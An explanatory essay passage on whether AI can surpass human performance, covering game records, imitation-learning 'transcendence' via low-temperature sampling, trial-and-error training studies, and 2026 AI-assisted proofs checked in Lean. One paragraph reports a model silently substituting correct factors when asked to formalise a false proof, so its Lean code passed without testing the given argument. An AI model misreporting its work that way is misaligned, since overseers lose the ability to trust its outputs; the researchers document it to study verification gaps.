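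The date when AI finished crossing the human performance range in Go is an inference. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games in 100 against the May version. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that the newer version would beat Ke Jie more than half the time if the May version could beat him in more than 11 per cent of games.

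According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), a draughts program called Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 and became champion when cancer forced Tinsley to withdraw. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his team worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the start. No future machine, however intelligent, can beat an opponent who plays that way, so how far machines can surpass the best people depends partly on the task.

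AI took only about three years to cross the measured range of human skill at recognising objects in photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the lower end of that range on a test of five people, who had five guesses to name the main object in a picture. Their median error rate was 19 per cent. A program beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent. Three years later another reached 4.5 per cent, slightly better than the 5.1 per cent of the more accurate of two people who had practised. Few people ever try to get good at this task, so the real human limit may be higher. Image programs had also existed for more than fourteen years before one reached the level of a beginner.

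Decades are typical for the games, then, but it isn't obvious that they are the right thing to count. In the forum discussion *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, the original poster counts from the first program at a minimal level to the first superhuman one, so it doesn't matter that AlphaZero surpassed people within hours of playing itself. The poster allows that the hours may be more relevant to forecasting how fast a transformative system would improve. The decades include the time people spent inventing better methods and waiting for faster computers, whereas the hours show what a good method can do once somebody has it. Language models went from failing at four-digit addition to a reported proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in about three years, which looks closer to the timescale for the photographs than to the one for chess.

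We also can't learn much from these records about systems that imitate people. Chess and draughts programs chose their moves mainly by searching ahead through possible games, so there was no reason for them to stall at the strength of a human champion. There might be a reason for a model that learns from human text to stall at human level.

### What the similarity of brains shows

The usual evidence that human intelligence spans a narrow range is that human brains are nearly identical, so a small change to a dull mind should be enough to make a brilliant one. AI Impacts compares this to a yard of rocket cars that all look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl because their fuel tanks are broken. A visitor whose own car isn't quite as fast as the slowest of them might conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon go hundreds. But repairing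 a slow rocket car takes only an afternoon because somebody has already designed a fast one, and the visitor may be two centuries of engineering away from that design.

A commenter on the essay wondered whether computers could improve quickly without a new design, as a broken rocket car does when someone repairs it and it performs as designed. The author, Katja Grace, replied that the most advanced AI is by definition the best that people have designed, and that if a good design existed and only needed repairs, it would be strange if a heavily funded field had not made them.

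The same commenters' page has a better argument for a narrow range, based on evolution instead of differences between people. Chimpanzees and humans separated recently, so if selection for intelligence was never very strong, evolution can't have made many design changes between the two. Grace accepted that this would make the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human short, since that distance does seem to come from design improvements, but she wasn't sure that selection had been weak.

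AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gathers evidence from outside AI and concludes that the range of human ability is wide compared with the range below it. For example, in 1957 the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, even though all of them were good enough to work there. The page notes that most of its examples of machine progress are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. It doesn't estimate how far ability could extend beyond the human level, and Grace told a commenter that AI far beyond human abilities is likely. The rocket car analogy undermines the claim that machines will get there quickly, but it is compatible with her view that they are likely to get there eventually.

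It may also be a mistake to rank minds on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs an axis on which every mind ranks higher or lower than every other. AI systems are hard to place on such an axis. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that systems that outdo people on advanced mathematics problems sometimes fail at elementary-school ones. Such a system has passed the human range at some tasks but not others, so there may be no single year in which AI as a whole passes it.

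### A machine that is only as good as a person

Someone who rejects all the arguments so far can still think that human-level machines would lead to a kind of superintelligence. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but a trained model is a file of weights that a developer can copy, and each copy then needs only the chips to run it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a model as capable as a skilled engineer and enough chips to run 100,000 copies at ten times human speed. Each copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works 40, so it does the work of 42 engineers. Together the copies do the work of 4.2 million engineers, though none has an ability that a skilled engineer lacks.

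Speed alone can decide a contest. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong StarCraft professional 5–0. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that the machine compares less favourably with people if the rules stop it giving commands faster than a human can.

It helps much less where the work involves waiting. Here are three imaginary projects that would each take a person 100 weeks:

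| Project | Weeks of thinking | Weeks of waiting | Total at 10 times the speed | Total at 100 times the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Designing software and trying it on users | 70 | 30 | 37 | 30.7 |
| Testing a drug on animals | 20 | 80 | 82 | 80.2 |

Running more copies of a model doesn't make a single experiment finish sooner, though the copies can plan many experiments at once if there are enough laboratories to run them. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting ten thousand of them provides fewer independent opinions than consulting ten thousand people.

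Language models already have the advantage of broad knowledge. Human experts specialise, and a commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarked that a system equal to the expert in every field would be far more capable than any one person, even if it never combined what it knew across fields. In the main reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a commenter called GPT-4 "width superhuman" and compared it to Amazon's recommendation system. No person could recommend products to a hundred million customers, but someone who studied a single customer closely would probably do better for that customer. He also thought GPT-4 was worse than people at picking up a pattern from a few examples. Broad knowledge doesn't make up for that when a problem is new and examples are few.

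The argument assumes a machine that equals skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, including tasks that take months. If a model fails at some step of a job, every copy will usually fail at it too, and the company will then be short of people who can do that step. This is a serious gap in the argument when it is applied to the uneven systems of 2026, though it would matter less with each weakness developers removed.

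If they removed nearly all of them, copying and speed would produce what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, and also his collective form if the copies worked together well enough. Copying and speed alone wouldn't produce his quality form. Hubinger and colleagues similarly judge a system by how well it does at an individual task, so they count it as only narrowly superhuman even if it can simulate many slightly superhuman minds for long periods.

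An average chess player, rated 1500, could expect to score about one point in 2,850 games against Carlsen at his peak. Having ten times as long to think and a room full of identical colleagues would help the player, but probably not enough to make the match even. The group would need to become better at chess or build a better player. Similarly, how soon copies of a human-level AI could build a better mind depends on what many copies can achieve in AI research.

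## Whether a model trained to imitate can outperform the people it imitates

Researchers can test the objection that an imitator can do no better than its source. They can train a model only on the recorded behaviour of people whose skill is known, then measure the model's skill in the same way. Chess suits this well because websites store huge numbers of games along with the players' ratings.

An imitator generally isn't meant to outperform the expert it learns from or to find better strategies, according to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025). The exceptions they list add another mechanism for improving on the expert's demonstrations.

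There were early signs that imitation alone could be enough to outperform the people imitated. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe training nine programs to predict the moves of players at nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1900. Each program played above the level of the players it had learned from. The researchers compared facing the 1100 version to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, who tend to average out each other's mistakes. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asked whether human performance would be a ceiling for AI more generally, and said he had found little discussion of the question.

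### The chess experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named and defined the effect in *Transcendence*. Transcendence occurs when a model trained only to imitate scores better, on average, than every source in its training data. To look for it, they took chess games that people played on Lichess in 2023 and removed those with players above a certain rating. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict each game one character at a time.

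The models were tiny by the standards of language models, with 50 million weights. They never saw a board or the rules, only strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and had no information about which players were better. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, 100 at each of three strengths, and lost any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five attempts. Even so, two of the three beat their sources:

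| Highest player rating in the training games | Model's rating at its best setting | Gain over the best source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 | about 450 to 500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 | about 200 |
| 1500 | no higher than its sources | none |

By the standard Elo formula, a gain of 450 points means the first model could expect to score about 93 points in 100 games against the strongest player it had learned from. So the ceiling objection doesn't hold for all imitators. But the gain shrank as the source players got better, and it was gone by the time their ratings reached 1500, roughly the rating of an average player.

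The models performed best at a low "temperature", which makes a model choose its most likely move more often. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts a player would, and none outperformed the players it imitated. The two successes came when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.001.

### Why the most common answer can beat every source

Suppose that three people answer the same yes-or-no questions, that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$. Exactly two are right with probability $3\times0.6^2\times0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, which is better than any of the three. For an odd number $n$ of people who are each right with probability $p$, the general formula is

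$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

and the gain grows quickly with the size of the group:

| People, each right 60% of the time | Majority right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

By the same arithmetic, if each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 people is right about 2 per cent of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives the two conditions for a majority vote to work on such questions: each person has to do better than chance, and their errors mustn't be highly correlated.

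When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most people get it wrong. If 20 of 100 people know a country's capital and the other 80 each name a random city, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one.

A single model can get the same benefit without anyone holding a vote. A model that has learned to imitate a crowd of players predicts how often they would choose each move, so its probabilities are already something like a count of votes. To sample at temperature $T$, the software raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

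$$P_T(i)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here is what that does in an invented position where players choose between a good move, two blunders and a brilliant move that hardly anyone sees:

| Move | $T=1$ | $T=0.5$ | $T=0.1$ | $T=0.001$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good move | 40% | 47.9% | 91.2% | 100% |
| First blunder | 30% | 26.9% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Second blunder | 29% | 25.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
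| Brilliant move | 1% | 0.03% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the players blunder in this position, but they choose different bad moves. The model blunders as often as they do at a temperature of 1, but plays the good move every time at 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues proved two results for a model that has unlimited data and imitates perfectly, when every source faces the same situations and contributes equally. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score equals the average of the sources' scores, so at least one source does as well or better. Sampling at a low enough temperature makes the model outscore its best source if, and only if, always choosing the most likely answer would outscore that source. This condition nearly restates the result, so the theorem doesn't predict which groups an imitator will beat.

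They also gave two cases where the condition holds. In one, several experts are each reliable in some situations and choose at random in the rest. In the other, a single expert knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one, and a low-temperature copy leaves out the random moves. Similarly, psychologists found long before language models that a simple formula fitted to an expert's judgements often predicts outcomes better than the expert does, because the formula is more consistent.

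The details of the chess games fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move the 1000-rated model made at a low temperature, and after the moves it would have made at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by only about two percentage points, from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions where the lower temperature helped a lot, as one would expect if weak players do reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment. The model was still a weak player, but it avoided some of the worst mistakes of the players it imitated, and it chose the move Stockfish rated best 30 per cent of the time instead of 23.

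### What shared errors do to the gain

The 98 per cent in the table of majorities depends on the errors being independent. If all 101 people learned the answers from the same bad textbook, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as each person alone.

Partly shared errors are more realistic. Suppose each person is right three times in four on 70 per cent of the questions, but only one time in four on the other 30 per cent, which contain a tempting mistake. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a very large crowd's majority vote will be right on nearly all of the first kind and wrong on nearly all of the second, so adding more people can't raise its accuracy above 70 per cent.

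*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general proof that, as a crowd grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that something its members share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared influence never does this, the majority still converges on the truth, and correlation only slows the convergence.

Chess players often make the same mistakes as one another. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues show a position where, according to their models, players keep choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of around 1500. A model trained to imitate weaker players and sampled at low temperature would presumably make that mistake every time.

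Recent work on combining AI models finds the same limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which, for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models got the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between models is a better guide to the right answer when their errors are less correlated, and that asking one model repeatedly tends to reproduce its errors.

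Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit for a single model its modal ceiling. If a user samples many answers and takes the most common one, accuracy can't in the long run exceed the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. On the other problems, more samples only make the wrong answer more certain to win. Low-temperature sampling goes almost directly to this limit. (For long answers the match is only approximate, because choosing the likeliest token at each step needn't produce the likeliest whole answer.)

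Zhang and colleagues think a lack of diversity explains why their 1500 model gained nothing. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The 1500-rated player is weaker mostly for lack of knowledge, which other 1500-rated players lack too. In support, they found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the datasets with higher caps. They could only check this for positions that occurred more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, where many games are decided.

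Maia is a reason to doubt that 1500 is a limit of imitation, since its versions reportedly played better than the people they imitated, up to a rating of 1900. Anderson and colleagues don't give the versions' ratings in that announcement, so the gains at the top may have been small. But the 1500 model might also have stalled because it was a small network that wasn't given the board position. A larger model that was given it might have learned more from the same games.

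Repeating the experiment with better models and higher rating caps would help settle this, but no direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest recent work, *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), describes a chess model that always plays the legal move it scores highest. The model reached a rating of 1837 after learning from a billion games between players rated 1800 or more. This result doesn't test transcendence, because the training games had no upper limit on ratings and, as Badanin notes, the model's rating isn't on the same scale as the players'.

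Evidence from language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures. That fits their account, but they didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

### Two further routes

Besides voting, a group can outperform its members by sending each question to the member who knows most about it, or by combining facts that different members know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call these skill selection and skill generalization, and call the voting effect skill denoising. They tested all three on invented facts, so the answers couldn't have been in the models' pretraining data.

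Abreu and colleagues took a large network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the people and places in it with fictional ones. Simulated experts, each with a different set of true and false beliefs, then wrote short paragraphs about these fictional people and places. The researchers trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences about the facts.

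**Denoising.** In an experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief in place of each fact they didn't know. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. The gain is much larger than in chess because the experiment made the experts' errors independent, which real experts' errors rarely are.

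**Selection.** The next experiment divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made each expert more accurate in some than in others. A setting controlled how far the experts kept to the areas they knew, and the model did better the more they did so. The experts knew only 1 per cent of all the facts in one version and 10 per cent in another, but with enough experts the model was nearly always right.

A model can outscore the people it imitates if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose half the questions on a test are about law and half are about chemistry. A lawyer gets 90 per cent of the law questions right and 10 per cent of the chemistry questions, and a chemist does the reverse, so each scores 50 per cent overall. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that copies them at a temperature of 1 also scores 50 per cent. But if each writes 90 per cent of the text on their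 own subject, the model scores $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, or 82 per cent. At low temperature, it always follows the specialist and scores 90 per cent.

Abreu and colleagues proved a general condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Write $r_x(a)$ for how well $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ for the share of the writing on $x$ that comes from $a$. For the model to beat both of them in this way, it must be true that

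$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

The condition is that people who know more about a subject write more of the text about it. This seems roughly true of tax law and much less true of diets.

The third experiment tested generalization with questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which town an invented scientist comes from, and another might know which river runs through that town, but neither could say which river runs through the scientist's home town. This time the experts wrote nothing false. The model also trained on up to 80,000 two-step facts of the same form, where a single expert knew both steps. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly.

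Combining the facts was much harder. When the model had to answer directly, it got 34 per cent of the questions right, against 20 per cent for a shortcut based on simple statistics about which names appear together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model could first write down the intermediate step (the town, in this example), it got more than 60 per cent right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the problem back into selection, because each step is one that some expert knew.

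### How far above its sources each route can take a model

Denoising leads a model to the answer that its sources give most often. When the sources make different mistakes, as the invented experts did, the model can be much more accurate than any of them. Denoising improves little on the best human work, which has fewer random slips and where the remaining errors more often come from things nobody in the field knows yet.

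Selection can make a model as good as the best source on each question. That could make it an expert in every field, but not a better chemist than the best chemist. With denoising as well, the model could perform about as well as the best specialist in any subject does on her best day.

Generalization has no such obvious limit. Every theorem follows from known axioms by accepted steps, so in principle a model could get very far by combining known steps. The experiment tested combinations of only two steps, and the model often failed even at those. Longer chains are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right about 37 per cent of the time unless something catches the errors. The model would also have to choose which steps to combine, and nearly all combinations lead nowhere. The two-step questions identified exactly which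 facts the model needed, but a mathematician looking for a proof has no such help.

Abreu and colleagues leave a fourth possibility, skill discovery, outside their framework. In the generalization experiment, no single expert knew the answer, but the experts' paragraphs together contained everything needed to work it out. Skill discovery adds knowledge that wasn't there before, as when someone measures a new material or finds a better way to play an opening. Zhang and colleagues likewise write that their results are no evidence that a model can produce novel solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

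Another chess transformer gives some idea of how hard this is for an imitator. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that the model followed the rules reliably even in positions very unlike those in its training data. But it struggled when it needed long-term planning or new strategies, for example in Horde, a chess variant in which one side has a large crowd of pawns.

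Low-temperature sampling even makes discoveries less likely. In the invented position above, the model plays the brilliant move once in a hundred games at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature removes that move along with the blunders, because the model's probabilities reflect only how often people choose a move, and people rarely choose either. AlphaGo's Move 37 was also a brilliant move that people would rarely choose. A program needs some evidence about which rare moves win to keep such moves and still drop the blunders, and it can get that evidence by trying them.

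## Whether trial-and-error training goes beyond human examples

In trial-and-error training, an automatic checker usually tests whether a language model's attempts succeed. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### How the training works

Suppose that developers have a pretrained model and a mathematics problem whose answer they know to be 72. One round of training has four steps:

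1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with some reasoning and a final answer. The temperature has to be high enough for the attempts to differ.
2. The checker gives 1 to each attempt that ends in 72 and 0 to the rest.
3. The training software subtracts the average score from each score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
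4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the right attempts become more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these adjusted scores.

The next round uses another problem and the slightly changed model. Comparing each attempt with its group is the main idea of an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the de facto standard.

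Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt that the model $\pi_\theta$ writes, and $r$ is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. So $J$ is the chance that an attempt at a randomly chosen problem succeeds. The formula doesn't reward resemblance to human work, although developers sometimes add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

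The checker in this example grades only the final answer. An attempt with two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks, and every token in it becomes more likely. Training works anyway because good steps appear in successful attempts more often than bad ones, and the difference adds up over many thousands of attempts.

### The need for a first success

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every adjusted score is 0, and the weights stay as they were. The model has to succeed by luck at least once before training can make success more likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$:

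| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Average number of attempts until the first success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |

Human examples still matter at the start of trial-and-error training. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write any particular 20-token answer about once in $10^{100}$ attempts, so it would never have a success to learn from. Pretraining on human text raises the chance of success on many problems to one in a hundred or better. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* notes that rewards are especially scarce when a subject or style of reasoning is new to the model.

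Human examples determine which problems a model can start on in trial-and-error training, but they don't necessarily limit what it can eventually learn to solve. Learning to solve the first problems may help the model solve harder ones. Researchers disagree about how far this process can go.

### Go without human games

Trial-and-error training has taken one program beyond the best human players. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of its Go program that was trained without any human games. It started with random moves and played against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

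For each position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move the program searched ahead, using the network to decide which continuations to examine, and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the move the search ranked highest and the eventual winner of the game. The next search started from better guesses and so found better moves. In a sense the network was still imitating, but it was imitating the combination of network and search, which played better than the network alone and improved whenever the network did.

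For comparison, DeepMind trained the same kind of network on the games of human experts. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within a day of training.

Go suited this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so a computer can simulate a game perfectly with very little computation, and every finished game has a clear winner. Self-play also gives the program successes to learn from at the start. One side wins every game, however badly both play, so half of the program's attempts succeed. The opponent then improves at the same rate as the program. A program that tries to prove a theorem by writing random symbols has no early successes to learn from, because all of its attempts are equally worthless.

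AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that machines can surpass people without human examples. It is weaker evidence about language models, because most of the problems they work on lack a built-in opponent and the models depend on human text for their first successes.

### Whether language models learn anything new

Yue and colleagues asked whether trial-and-error training lets a language model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, because a model that solves a problem one time in fifty will usually fail it on a single attempt. The share of problems a model solves within $k$ attempts is its pass@$k$.

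For mathematics, the researchers compared four general-purpose pretrained models, with between 7 and 32 billion weights, with versions that others had trained further by trial and error. They used six sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition questions, and gave both versions of each model the same prompts, with no worked examples. They made similar comparisons for programming and for questions about images.

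With one attempt at each problem, the trained models solved more problems than the original models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every set of mathematics problems. On the Minerva set, the original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of hard competition problems, another trained model was nearly 30 per cent ahead of its original with one attempt but fell behind with more.

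As a hypothetical example, a model solves problem A on 20 per cent of its attempts before training and problem B on 2 per cent. After training, it solves A on 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B, because the changes that helped with A made the approach that works for B extremely rare.

| Attempts allowed | Problems solved before training (average) | Problems solved after training (average) |
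| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The original models could have guessed some answers correctly in 128 attempts, so Yue and colleagues checked their reasoning by hand. They read every correct answer to the school-arithmetic problems that a model solved on fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The original model solved 25 such problems and used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them, while the trained model did so on 23 of 25. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

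The researchers concluded that current trial-and-error training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of solutions it can reach. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend that range. In these experiments, models gained new abilities by copying a better source rather than by trial and error, the reverse of what happened in Go.

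*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model with 14 billion weights. Training raised its single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, but its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is weak evidence by itself, since it would amount to one problem on a set of 30.

Other researchers have found the opposite. In ProRL, a 2025 project at the chip company Nvidia, researchers trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it could then solve some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues with a curriculum, a selection and ordering of training problems that lets the model learn from those within reach before it meets harder ones.

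*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the most helpful account of how new abilities could arise. It argues that training improves a model on sub-tasks it can already solve, and that the model then joins them into chains of reasoning that the original didn't produce. If a problem takes forty steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a trillion attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it will solve the problem on about 1.5 per cent of its attempts. Given 1,000 attempts, the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once and the original would almost certainly fail, although the original could already do each step.

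So the two sides disagree less than it seems. Making a model more reliable at short tasks may count as only sharpening abilities it already had, but it can also let the model routinely finish long tasks that it had almost no chance of completing before. Whether a solution was already within the model's range is also a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts, so they limited their tests to a practical number.

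The measurements by Yue and colleagues seem to show that a short period of training on a fixed set of problems mostly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already sometimes solve. They don't rule out that trial and error can do more, and Yue and colleagues suggested more training and longer interaction with an environment as ways to get further. The largest developers have since put far more computing power into this stage. Nobody outside those companies can repeat the comparison on their best models, but anyone can look at what the models have done.

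### The mathematics of 2026

When an AI system solves a problem that no person had solved, its solution can't be a copy of a human one. In the first months of 2026, AI systems proved several minor conjectures. In May, an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs among $n$ points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published ten more proofs in August.

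The Navier–Stokes result came in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's system proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official prize problem accepts this version. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together and wrote some 130 billion tokens.

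OpenAI's staff guided the search. They chose the problem after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. About a hundred agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, so the staff gave that solution to the rest. Later, they passed the most useful ideas from group to group.

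There is a dispute over how much the system relied on other mathematicians' work. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of adopting a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using. OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied that the work came from theirs, though the final proof did follow a similar method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

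In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, many with formal proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes three further claims from later that month. The first extends the Kakeya conjecture, about turning a thin needle in as little space as possible, from three dimensions to any number. The second is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how fast algorithms can be, is false. The third is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation.

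Then on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how prime numbers are spread out and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's model, for about six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

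### How much of it people have checked

Most confidence in these results comes from Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs so that software checks every step. After a successful check, people still have to decide whether the statement in the code correctly expresses the famous problem, and whether the code matches the proof in ordinary language, if there is one.

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody can read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand. Several separately written programs then checked the proof, and two of those programs have themselves been proved unable to accept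 a false proof. The specialists certified the result within a day. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, put his confidence at 98 or 99 per cent.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's 166-page paper on its Navier–Stokes proof with the accompanying Lean code and found that the two contain different arguments. For example, OpenAI's paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, while the code needs five, which is a weaker result. To show how such gaps arise, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The false proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The model returned Lean code that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and the code passed the check. The claim was true, but the check did not test the argument that the model was supposed to translate.

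The paper could contain errors even though the theorem holds. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code solves the problem. But the Israeli newspaper Globes, citing the BBC, reported on 2 December that researchers were less confident in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof.

Five physicists whom OpenAI had brought together checked the Yang–Mills result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, after confirming that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. They also said that they didn't fully understand the written proof, which OpenAI hadn't released. The result covers only the first half of the prize problem. Alpöge and Buckmaster have claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force, but in late November Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle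 & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it.

At least one of the hardest problems in mathematics therefore has an AI-assisted solution that independent experts have certified, and others probably do too. This shows that systems built on human text can do more than reproduce what people have already worked out. It is less clear how much trial-and-error training contributed, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company trained its model. A system that runs thousands of agents and can check their work could also find rare solutions that each agent would almost always miss.

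The results also differ in how far they went beyond earlier work. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that with ten Balabans it "would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the machine did a very large amount of skilled work that there had not been enough people to do. Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

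### Proofs and questions

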